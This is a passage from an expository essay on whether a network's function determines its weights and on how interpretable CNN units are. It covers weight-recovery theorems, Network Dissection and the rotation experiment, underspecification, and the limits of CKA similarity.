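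The two networks for |x| show how this differs from merely containing the information. Suppose the inputs −1 and 1 belong to one class and 0 to another. The input x contains enough information to tell the classes apart, but no single threshold on x separates them, because 0 lies between −1 and 1. Network A's hidden layer maps −1, 0 and 1 to the points (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and Network B's maps them to (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). In both networks, a straight line can separate the point for 0 from the other two.

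So the requirement constrains how a layer arranges the classes, but not which units produce that arrangement. More generally, we could replace the last representation with any reversible linear mixture of its units and undo the mixing in the final weights. Every score would stay the same, so we can't use accuracy to single out a basis. The next section describes an experiment that rotates a layer in this way.

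The accuracy also leaves most of the last representation unconstrained. A label depends only on the differences between the ten scores, and nine differences determine all the rest. The label therefore depends on at most nine independent directions in a space of 1,440 dimensions. Changes along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 1,431, do not affect it. Those directions may encode background colour, camera angle or nothing of interest without changing the accuracy.

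The nine directions also need not represent what people mean by the labels. The lipstick classifier in the opening section relied on other parts of the face, and Fano's inequality gives the same number of bits for a given accuracy whichever cue a network uses.

### Recovering the weights from the whole function

We can say much more about a network's layers if we know the entire function it computes, and not just its accuracy. Network B shows that a function doesn't determine a network's weights the way it determines a Fourier series. But mathematicians have found conditions under which the function does determine the weights, except for trivial alternatives.

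In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that if a network has one hidden layer of tanh units and no smaller network computes the same function, that function determines the network's weights, except for the order and signs of the hidden units. (Tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1.) The signs are ambiguous because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so we can flip the sign of every weight and bias entering a unit and every weight leaving it without changing the function.

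Charles Fefferman extended the theorem to any number of layers in 1994. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, give a short version with these conditions:

- No weight is zero.
- The biases within a layer are not zero and all differ in absolute value.
- If one unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of those two weights is not a fraction with a small denominator, where "small" means up to 100 times the number of units in the layer.

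The proof extends the function to complex inputs, where tanh has poles, points at which it becomes infinite. The poles of a first-layer unit are evenly spaced, and one can calculate the size of its weight from the spacing. In the next layer, infinitely many poles cluster around each of these. This repeats in deeper networks, so one can count the layers by counting the levels of clustering.

Fefferman and Markel illustrate the theorem with an unknown network sealed in a black box. We can't look inside, but we can observe its output for any input we choose, and in principle that is enough to determine every weight. An owner who withholds the weights may therefore be unable to keep them secret. Recovering them still wouldn't make the network intelligible, because we would only have the same list of numbers the owner could have given us.

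The theorem also assumes that the outputs are known exactly. The networks 100·tanh(0.01x) and 1,000·tanh(0.001x) compute different functions, so exact outputs distinguish them. But for x between −1 and 1, their outputs differ by less than 0.00004, so anyone who measures less precisely than that can't tell which pair of weights the network has.

### Reading the creases of a ReLU network

ReLU networks allow a more practical method of recovering the weights. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined along creases, and each crease marks where a unit switches on or off. Rolnick and Körding query a network at points along a line, find the creases where the slope changes, and work out the weights from them.

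For example, a first-layer unit relu(x + 2y − 3) produces a straight crease along x + 2y = 3. Someone who finds two points on it, such as (3, 0) and (1, 1), can recover the weights and bias up to a common factor. Creases from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones. Suppose the first layer computes relu(x) and relu(y), and a second-layer unit computes relu(2relu(x) + relu(y) − 1). Its crease is the horizontal line y = 1 where x is negative, and the line y = 1 − 2x where x and y are both positive. The change in slope from 0 to −2 shows that the weight on relu(x) is twice the weight on relu(y).

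Rolnick and Körding prove that the method recovers a fully connected ReLU network, up to reordering and rescaling, under two conditions. First, the function must change slope wherever a unit switches. This condition fails if, for example, a later layer outputs zero on both sides of the crease. Second, whenever a weight connects two units, their creases must cross somewhere, because otherwise there is no bend to measure. The theorem also excludes a set of networks that has zero probability of being drawn at random. This exclusion matters because Ramakrishnan's three-unit networks are a counterexample to the version without it, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) stated in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*.

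In experiments, Rolnick and Körding very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Some of these networks had learned to classify handwritten digits. The researchers sometimes failed to recover a small fraction of the second-layer weights, partly because some weights have no effect on the function. For example, if two connected units are never active together, slightly changing the weight between them doesn't change any output.

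Grigsby and colleagues call such extra freedoms *hidden symmetries*. For each of several small layouts, they drew 5,000 random settings of the weights and estimated the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights could alter the function. The table gives the share of settings that reached the theoretical maximum. Reaching it suggests that a setting has no hidden symmetries.

| Inputs and units per hidden layer | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
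|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

When they kept the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly instead. All these networks were untrained and tiny compared with image classifiers, so the percentages don't apply to a trained CNN, but they suggest that we can't assume uniqueness in deep networks.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that almost every layout has a whole region of weight settings that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. This holds whenever the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two. They also construct networks where removing any unit would change the function, but the weights can still vary continuously without changing it.

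Zhang and Bölcskei give an exact criterion for when two ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1. They translate each network into a formula of many-valued logic, in which statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Apart from some degenerate cases, the networks are equivalent if and only if the rules of that logic can turn one formula into the other. This criterion doesn't immediately tell us what all the networks equivalent to a given one look like. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) works them out for one family of layouts and describes the general case beyond one hidden layer as largely uncharacterised.

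### The special case of convolution

Most of these theorems concern fully connected networks, and CNNs do not necessarily satisfy their conditions. We can write a convolutional layer as a fully connected layer, but most of its weights are then zero, because each filter covers only a small window, and the rest repeat from one position to the next. This structure violates Fefferman's conditions on both weights and biases. It also makes CNNs a set of probability zero among fully connected networks, so a theorem that holds "except on a set of probability zero" might fail for every CNN.

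Rolnick and Körding expect their algorithm to work on convolutional layers, but it would treat every position of a filter as a separate unit, so the two convolutional layers of the small CNN would count as 10,464 units instead of 16. Pooling adds its own creases, and the algorithm doesn't apply to networks that use it.

Researchers have proved stronger results for CNNs that use a polynomial in place of ReLU. *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) proves that when each unit raises its input to a fixed power, the network's function almost always determines its filters up to rescaling. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) proves that for typical polynomials of high enough degree, almost every function the network can compute comes from just one setting of the filters. In a network with several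 channels per layer, the filters can be unique only up to the order of the channels, because reordering the channels doesn't change the function.

Uniqueness doesn't make the weights easy to find, either. *Expand-and-Cluster* reports that a network trained to imitate another of the same size and layout usually fails to arrive at the same weights. Its method recovers them by training larger networks and clustering their units. The paper's conclusion lists the skip connections of modern CNNs as a case that still needs analysis.

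All these results are about the function a particular network computes, not the rule its training labels follow. Two networks trained on the same pictures will generally compute slightly different functions, so they may not have similar units even if each function determines its own network's weights.

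## Changing the representation while holding accuracy fixed: the rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of a trained network to test whether its units would still match concepts that people have words for. A rotation mixes the units reversibly, so the network can undo it and its scores stay the same. They first needed a way to decide automatically what a unit detects, if anything, so they developed a method called Network Dissection.

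### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method compares a unit's activation maps with pictures in which people have labelled what appears and where. Bau and colleagues merged several such datasets into one, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"). It covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to a whole picture.

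The procedure for one unit has four steps:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture, filling the gaps by interpolation, and mark the region where the activation is above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked region with the region that people labelled for each concept in turn.

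The comparison uses a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

Both totals cover the whole data set, except for pictures with no labels of the concept's type (no textures, for example). A unit is a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If it exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, it counts only as a detector for the one with the highest IoU. The number of *unique detectors* in a layer is the number of different concepts that its units detect, so ten units that detect lamps add only one to the count.

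A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a unit's marked region and the labelled lamps each cover 10,000 pixels, an overlap of 770 pixels is enough, because 770 / (20,000 − 770) is just over 0.04. The other 92% of the marked region can lie outside the lamps, so the name "lamp detector" overstates how well a unit that only just passes picks out lamps. Such a unit still does far better than chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking.

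The 0.5% threshold also favours concepts that take up little space. A concept that covers 20% of all pixels can't score above about 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, even if the whole marked region lies inside it. Bolei Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried other thresholds in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. With looser thresholds, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. One unit that responded to horses and another that responded to paintings were both relabelled as detectors of brown. The researchers prefer the tight threshold because it brings out what is specific to each unit. That seems reasonable, but a unit's label depends partly on this choice.

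### Checking the labels against people

Bau and colleagues checked the labels that Network Dissection gave to units in AlexNet, an early deep CNN with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. They used a version trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Paid raters saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had examined the same unit.

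At conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. At conv1, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect. Some disagreements were slight. For example, a unit that people described as detecting horizontal lines got the automatic label "crosswalk".

The percentages cover only the units that people had already managed to interpret, 194 of the 256 at conv5. So raters accepted the automatic label for about 138 units, or just over half the layer.

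### Two explanations for interpretable units

Two hypotheses could explain why single units match concepts. The first is that most directions in the representation match a concept, so any direction we examine will probably reveal one, and units are not special. The second is that most directions match no concept, but training converges to a special basis in which single units match concepts.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had argued for the first hypothesis. They took pictures the network hadn't trained on and found the ones that most strongly activated a single unit, then did the same for a random direction in activation space. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top pictures for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results. They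 concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in the individual units.

The researchers judged these pictures by eye and looked only at the few that ranked highest. People are good at finding something in common among ten digits, especially when they allow descriptions such as "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". Network Dissection instead computes a score from every region above the threshold in the whole data set, so it can test the hypotheses against each other. If concepts lie along most directions, a rotation should replace one set of detectors with another of about the same size. If the natural basis is special, the rotation should reduce the number of detectors.

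### A rotation of two units

Suppose that a layer has one unit for lamps and one for beds, and that the next layer computes the score 3 × lamp − bed. To rotate the layer by 45 degrees, we replace the two units with these mixtures:

- Rotated unit 1 is 0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × bed.
- Rotated unit 2 is −0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × bed.

| Picture contains | Lamp unit, bed unit | Rotated units 1, 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
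| A lamp | 2, 0 | 1.41, −1.41 | 6 |
| A bed | 0, 2 | 1.41, 1.41 | −2 |
| Both | 2, 2 | 2.83, 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The next layer can get the same score from the rotated units if we change its weights from 3 and −1 to 1.41 and −2.83. For the lamp, 1.41 × 1.41 + 2.83 × 1.41 is 6, as before. No test of accuracy can tell the two versions apart. But rotated unit 1 responds equally to lamps and beds, so it is a poor detector of either. (Rotated unit 2 still does fairly well, since it is highest for a bed without a lamp. With hundreds of units the mixing is much more thorough. A random direction among 256 units gives each a typical weight of only 1/16.)

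The rotation doesn't destroy any information. We can recover the lamp unit as 0.71 × rotated unit 1 − 0.71 × rotated unit 2. The rotation also preserves distances, so the lamp picture and the bed picture are still 2.83 apart. Some common ways of comparing representations therefore don't detect rotations. In simulations, *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) found that representational similarity analysis, which compares patterns of similarity between inputs, rated rotated representations as highly similar to the originals. Scores on a measure that depends on the axes fell more for larger rotations.

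### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. They also tried partial rotations along the shortest path between the two bases, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew.

We can tell without an experiment that the rotation leaves accuracy the same, because the rest of the network can start by reversing it.

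Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365, a collection with 365 kinds of scene, and on one trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects. The number of detectors dropped in both networks, but it dropped more in the Places365 network, which started with more of them.

These results contradict the first hypothesis, at least for this layer. Random directions still have some meaning, since a fifth of the original count remained. Zhou and colleagues also show how Szegedy's team could have reached the opposite view. The top patches for one rotated direction looked consistently like heads, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower than the best single head unit's.

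We can write the reverse rotation directly into the algebra, but a real network would have to learn it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it could by freezing the lower layers of an AlexNet and retraining the upper layers from new random weights, once with the original representation and once with a rotated one. The network's accuracy was 50.3% before retraining and rose to 51.9% with the original representation and 51.7% with the rotated one. We would expect a small gap because the first retrained layer is fully connected and can learn weights that reverse the rotation.

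### Why the rotated layer is unusual

The network must compute the original conv5 layer before rotating it, so anyone who dissected the whole network would still find the original layer, with all its detectors, one step before the rotated one.

We can't remove it by having conv5 output the rotated values directly, because some of them are negative, like the −1.41 in the table, and a layer that ends in a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Nor can we rotate before the ReLU and undo the rotation afterwards. In the two-unit example, a picture with a lamp value of 2 and a bed value of 0 rotates to (1.41, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (1.41, 0). A picture with a value of 1 for each rotates to (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The original scores were 6 and 2, but later layers now receive the same values for both pictures, so they can't produce different scores.

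In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) prove that a linear change made before a ReLU can be reversed after it for all inputs only if it reorders the units, rescales them by positive numbers, or both. To test this on a five-layer CNN, they changed one layer's values before its ReLU, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings and rescalings did.

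This suggests that units are special because a ReLU switches each one on or off separately, so a network benefits from giving a feature its own unit when that feature must be switched separately. Without the ReLU, that benefit disappears. Godfrey and colleagues tested this prediction by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, and ConvNeXt, a later CNN.

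| Network | Last step of the rotated layer | Detectors after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fewer |
| ResNet-50, modified | No ReLU | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | No ReLU | More |

The main result recurs in a much deeper network, but it depends on the ReLU. The two networks without one had far fewer detectors in any basis. The modified ResNet-50 still classified 76.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so a network doesn't seem to need a special natural basis at this point to be accurate. Rotation unexpectedly increased the number of detectors in ConvNeXt, which the ReLU argument doesn't explain. If ConvNeXt's units were no different from other directions, rotating them should have made no difference.

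Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the cause more directly by changing which directions the activation function treats separately. He trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on pictures of digits and objects. In one example, a layer had 24 units, but he applied the activation function, tanh, along 48 other directions. He then swept a narrow cone through the space and counted the activations inside it to measure where they gathered. After training, the activations clustered around the directions he had chosen rather than the units' own directions. The untrained network showed no such pattern.

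Bird's experiments show that the activation function shapes the basis, whereas Bau's rotation could only show that a basis was special. But Bird measured clustering in small networks, which differs from matching a concept, and the autoencoders he used are not classifiers.

### A better basis than the natural one

Units do better than random directions, but other directions may do better still. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) looked for a better basis without using labels. Their method relies on many concepts being mutually exclusive. A patch of a car is not a patch of sky, so if each direction stood for one concept, only a few should respond to any given patch. They searched for a rotation with this property and used the Broden labels afterwards to score it.

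They replaced the 0.04 cut-off with a count averaged over every possible cut-off from 0 to 1. This equals the sum of all the detectors' IoU scores, so detectors with higher scores count for more. A second version counts each concept only once, as the number of unique detectors does.

The learned rotation scored higher than the natural basis on both measures in AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet18. In the fourth network, VGG16 with batch normalisation, it scored higher on the total but about the same on unique concepts. Some of the improvement may come from the thresholds, because the method learned a separate one for each of its directions, while the natural units kept the top 0.5% rule.

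If this holds up, the natural basis is only partly aligned with concepts, and rotating a layer can make it easier or harder to interpret. The original rotation experiment may also have removed less than it appeared to, because someone given only the rotated layer, without knowing the rotation, could search for a good basis in the same way. They might not recover the original units, but they would have no reason to give up on the layer just because its units matched few concepts.

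### Networks that training itself made less legible

Training might never produce a layer like the one rotated by hand. Bau and colleagues also trained several variants of the Places205 AlexNet, which offer a more natural comparison.

| Variant | Accuracy | Concept detectors in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats from new random weights | 50.0% | Similar numbers each time |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
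| Batch normalisation | 50.5% | Far fewer |

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Batch normalisation speeds up training by rescaling each unit's values over a batch of training pictures to a standard average and spread.

The batch-normalised network is the best example here of a more accurate network being less legible. It was slightly more accurate than the baseline but had far fewer detectors, even though nobody had rotated it. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. I don't find this convincing. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and a ReLU still follows, so by Godfrey's argument the natural basis should stay special. ResNet-152, a 152-layer network that uses batch normalisation throughout, also had more unique detectors than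 any other network they tested. The effect in AlexNet may be real, but it comes from one variant of one design, and we don't know the cause.

Because the repeats gave similar counts, a difference as large as the one for batch normalisation is unlikely to come from the random starting weights. The units or concepts themselves may still have differed between repeats.

Making a layer wider, by contrast, increased the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues widened conv5 from 256 units to 768, removed the fully connected layers above it, and connected each unit's average activation directly to the labels. On Places365, this network had many more unique detectors than the standard AlexNet and was half a percentage point less accurate. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, didn't significantly increase the number of unique detectors. The researchers suggest that the network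 may have run out of concepts that help it classify scenes, or out of capacity to separate them.

Besides being wider than the standard network, the wide network connects each unit directly to the label scores, which might make units more likely to match concepts even in a narrow layer. Zhou and colleagues added a version in which almost all the convolutional layers were three times as wide. It was half a point more accurate than the standard network and again had more detectors, but it used the same direct connection to the labels, so it can't separate the effect of width from the effect of that connection.

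### The correlation between detectors and accuracy

Bau and colleagues froze the last convolutional layer of many networks and trained a linear classifier on each for a new task, recognising 40 human actions in photographs. Networks with more unique object detectors generally did better. Zhou and colleagues found the same positive correlation on three other collections, of indoor scenes, scenes in general and objects.

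ResNet-152 was an exception. The version trained on ImageNet gave the best results on the action task, but it had fewer unique object detectors than the version trained on Places365. The researchers suggest that the detectors also need to suit the task. This is plausible, since networks did better on collections of objects when trained on ImageNet and on collections of scenes when trained on Places.

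The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The networks fall into two groups, those that learned from human labels and those that learned from tasks without them, such as colouring in a grey picture or solving a jigsaw puzzle. The labelled group had more object detectors and transferred better, so much of the correlation could reflect this difference between the groups. Network size could also contribute. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. ResNet had the most unique detectors, but VGG had the most in proportion to layer size.

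More recent work doesn't support a general rule that better networks have more interpretable units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people looked at pictures that strongly or weakly activated a unit and then guessed which of two new pictures would activate it. Across nine vision models, the more capable ones were not necessarily more interpretable. But the study covered only 80 features per model, and people may have done well by elimination because they had only two pictures to choose from.

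### Does interpretability need a separate measurement?

Bau and colleagues conclude that discriminative power neither guarantees interpretability nor requires it, so researchers must measure interpretability separately. The evidence that discriminative power does not guarantee interpretability is good, because two representations can carry the same information and support the same accuracy while their units match concepts to very different degrees. The batch-normalised AlexNet and the ResNet-50 without its ReLU suggest that training can produce such differences too.

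The evidence that accuracy doesn't require interpretability is less complete. The rotated network still computes the original conv5 before rotating it, so it doesn't show that a network could classify scenes equally well without forming interpretable units in any layer. The batch-normalised network had fewer detectors but still had some. An accurate network with almost no detectors in any layer would be stronger evidence.

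Interpretability and transfer accuracy can be correlated and still need separate measurements, just as height and weight do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a later paper by Bau and his co-authors, makes the broader point that accuracy doesn't reveal how a network solves its task, because networks that differ in their sensitivity to shapes and textures can all perform well.

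A more serious difficulty is that Network Dissection misses some concepts. It gives no credit for those that Broden lacks, such as Zhou and colleagues' examples of the corner of a room and the leg of a wooden stool, or for those that several units represent jointly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* objects that the method equates matching a concept with being interpretable, when the two don't always coincide. A unit might respond to a pattern that people recognise at once but have no word for.

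*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes two later methods, MILAN and DnD, that replace the fixed vocabulary with free-form descriptions of the images that activate a unit most. A unit could then count as interpretable even if its concept is missing from Broden, but these methods may also produce a description of a random direction, as Szegedy's team did.

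Gaps in Broden's vocabulary probably don't explain the 80% drop. Both versions of conv5 were tested against the same 1,197 concepts, so the vocabulary could account for the difference only if the rotated directions mostly matched concepts that people recognise but Broden leaves out. The raters judged only the original units, so their votes can't rule this out, but random directions are unlikely to match the unnamed concepts so often.

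The rotation experiment is usually cited to show that accuracy doesn't guarantee interpretability, but I think the result for the original units is at least as important to the dispute over black boxes. If a CNN's weights were only whatever numbers happened to produce the fit, its units should have matched concepts no better than random mixtures of them, but they did much better. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the structure is uninformative, even though many units matched no concept and others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The match alone doesn't show whether the network relies on its lamp detector to recognise a bedroom. Researchers have to test that by switching units off, as *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) did.

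## Comparing networks that reach the same accuracy

Training the same design twice may be enough to produce two equally accurate networks with different internal representations. Statisticians had already noticed a similar problem in much simpler models. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, considered a regression that uses the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations often come within 1% of the lowest error. His three example equations have almost no variables in common, so each leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident.

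Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, each time from new random weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He mentions this only briefly and doesn't explain how he told the solutions apart, which matters because reordering the units changes the weights but not the function.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that when several models fit the data equally well, statisticians can't determine which of them generated it. This limits what a good fit reveals about the world. Researchers can still examine a particular fitted model, but another model that fits equally well may look different inside.

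### Equal accuracy and unequal behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on ordinary test data. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random starting point. They then tested the networks on corrupted copies of the test pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in varied settings.

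| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracy varies far more on pixelated pictures than on clean ones. Sampling noise can't explain this, because it would account for only about 0.2 percentage points with 50,000 test pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures had little correlation with accuracy on corrupted ones, so nobody could have used it to identify the robust networks.

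The networks also disagree on individual pictures. Two networks that each have 24.1% error can disagree on at most 48.2% of pictures, which happens when they never misclassify the same one. The ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet pictures, a third of that maximum, so they share many of their mistakes. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 50.9%.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease) for the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration for a fifth.

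Networks that label pictures differently must differ internally, but the labels don't show where or by how much. To find out, researchers need a way to compare layers.

### Centred kernel alignment

We can't compare two networks unit by unit in the order they are stored, because the seventh unit of one has no special connection to the seventh unit of the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid this by comparing how the two layers relate pictures to one another. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), works as follows in its most common, linear form:

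1. Run the same pictures through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each.
2. Subtract each unit's average, so that its values are centred on zero.
3. In each network, take every pair of pictures, multiply their activations unit by unit and add up the products. The total is high if the two pictures activate the units in similar ways.
4. Put the totals for one network in a table K and those for the other in a table L, then compute

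CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of pictures i and j. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

The previous section described a layer with a lamp unit and a bed unit, and four pictures showing a lamp, a bed, both and neither. After centring, the pictures' activations are (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The lamp picture's activations have a dot product of 2 with themselves, −2 with the bed picture's and 0 with those of the other two. We can change this layer and compute the CKA between the changed layer and the original.

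| Change to the layer | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| Rotate it by 45 degrees | 1 |
| Double both units | 1 |
| Double the bed unit only | 0.86 |
| Multiply the bed unit by 10 | 0.71 |
| Delete the bed unit | 0.71 |

CKA is unaffected by rotation, because rotating a layer leaves all the totals in its table unchanged. It would therefore give the rotated AlexNet layer a perfect score against the original, even though the rotated layer has lost detectors. A high CKA means two layers arrange pictures in a similar way, but their units may respond to different things.

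On the other hand, CKA is sensitive to some changes that don't affect the network's output. Doubling one ReLU unit and halving the matching weights in the next layer leaves the output the same but lowers the score to 0.86. Multiplying the unit by ten lowers the score about as much as deleting it. A hundred copies of the bed unit would have the same effect as multiplying it by ten. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in the comparison, so networks can be equivalent in one exact sense and still have a low CKA.

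Kornblith and colleagues did not want a measure that ignores every reversible mixture of units, because it would give the same score to any two layers with at least as many independent units as there are pictures. They tested CKA on ten CNNs with the same ten-layer design and different starting weights, by checking whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with several methods based on canonical correlation, which ignore most reversible mixtures.

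### Where CKA misleads

A single picture can make the CKA score misleadingly low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider two identical copies of a layer's activations and move one picture's activations further and further in one copy. For a typical picture out of n, the CKA falls towards √d / (n − 1), where d is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 10,000 pictures and d = 25, that is 0.0005. If the next layer gives no weight to the direction of the move, the network's output doesn't change.

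The same theorem covers a more ordinary case, in which we push two classes further apart in one copy but the same boundary still separates them by the same margin. CKA will again fall. CKA can also stay almost the same when a representation changes in ways that matter. Davari and colleagues cite work by Ding and others in which removing low-variance directions hardly affected CKA, even when it significantly reduced a linear probe's accuracy.

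CKA can overstate the similarity between two layers when it is computed from too few pictures. If two layers of 1,440 units produced only independent random noise for 1,440 pictures, their CKA would be about 0.5. With a hundred times as many pictures, it would be about 0.01. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of this dependence on the ratio of units to pictures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a version of CKA that corrects the sums in the formula for this inflation. But a ratio of unbiased estimates can still be biased, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator and propose a related distance that does.

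Researchers haven't found a clearly better substitute. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that little work has examined whether such scores track differences in behaviour. In one set of tests it describes, no measure consistently did best.

### Networks with different training histories

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) uses CKA to test whether equally accurate networks develop similar internal representations if they finish training in the same way. Mutlu trained small CNNs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 units, and a fully connected layer of 128 units before the ten outputs.

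The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes through the data and then on 5 to 9 for ten passes, while the other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

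Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this criterion within 10,000 weight updates. To see whether their layers matched too, Mutlu computed a history score, which is 1 minus the CKA averaged over the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer. A score of zero would mean perfect agreement. The matched pairs' scores averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212.

More training didn't remove the difference. In a separate run of five pairs, the score averaged 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000. At 50,000 updates, the average gap in accuracy was only 0.18 points. The increase in the score may be due to chance, since five pairs are too few to establish a trend.

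In another control, both networks learned all ten digits throughout, but one began with upright digits and the other with digits rotated 90 degrees. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their scores averaged 0.162. The difference therefore doesn't depend on learning the labels in separate groups.

Mutlu also replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01. An ordinary ReLU unit that never becomes active stops learning, and such units might preserve traces of early training. With LeakyReLU, the score after 50,000 updates was lower in all five pairs, averaging 0.115 compared with 0.155 for ReLU. The difference wasn't statistically significant by the usual tests.

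The two layers still contained almost the same usable information about the digits. Mutlu froze the fully connected layer of each network after 10,000 updates and trained new linear probes on it. With 25 examples per digit, the probes did 1.0 point better on networks that had started with the digits 0 to 4. With 500 examples, the difference was 0.09 points, small enough for him to treat the two as practically equivalent.

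### How different are Mutlu's networks?

A history score of 0.139 is hard to interpret. Doubling one of the two units in the lamp-and-bed layer gives a CKA of 0.86, or a history score of 0.14, without changing what the network can do. Some of the difference between Mutlu's networks could be equally harmless.

The networks label some pictures differently, so the differences between them aren't all harmless. After 10,000 updates, the average error rates were 1.397% and 1.517%. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so on average they could disagree on at most 2.91% of the test set. Mutlu reports disagreement of 2.74%. If that figure covers the same test set of 10,000 digits, then on average both networks misclassified no more than about 17 of the same pictures, although each made roughly 140 to 150 mistakes.

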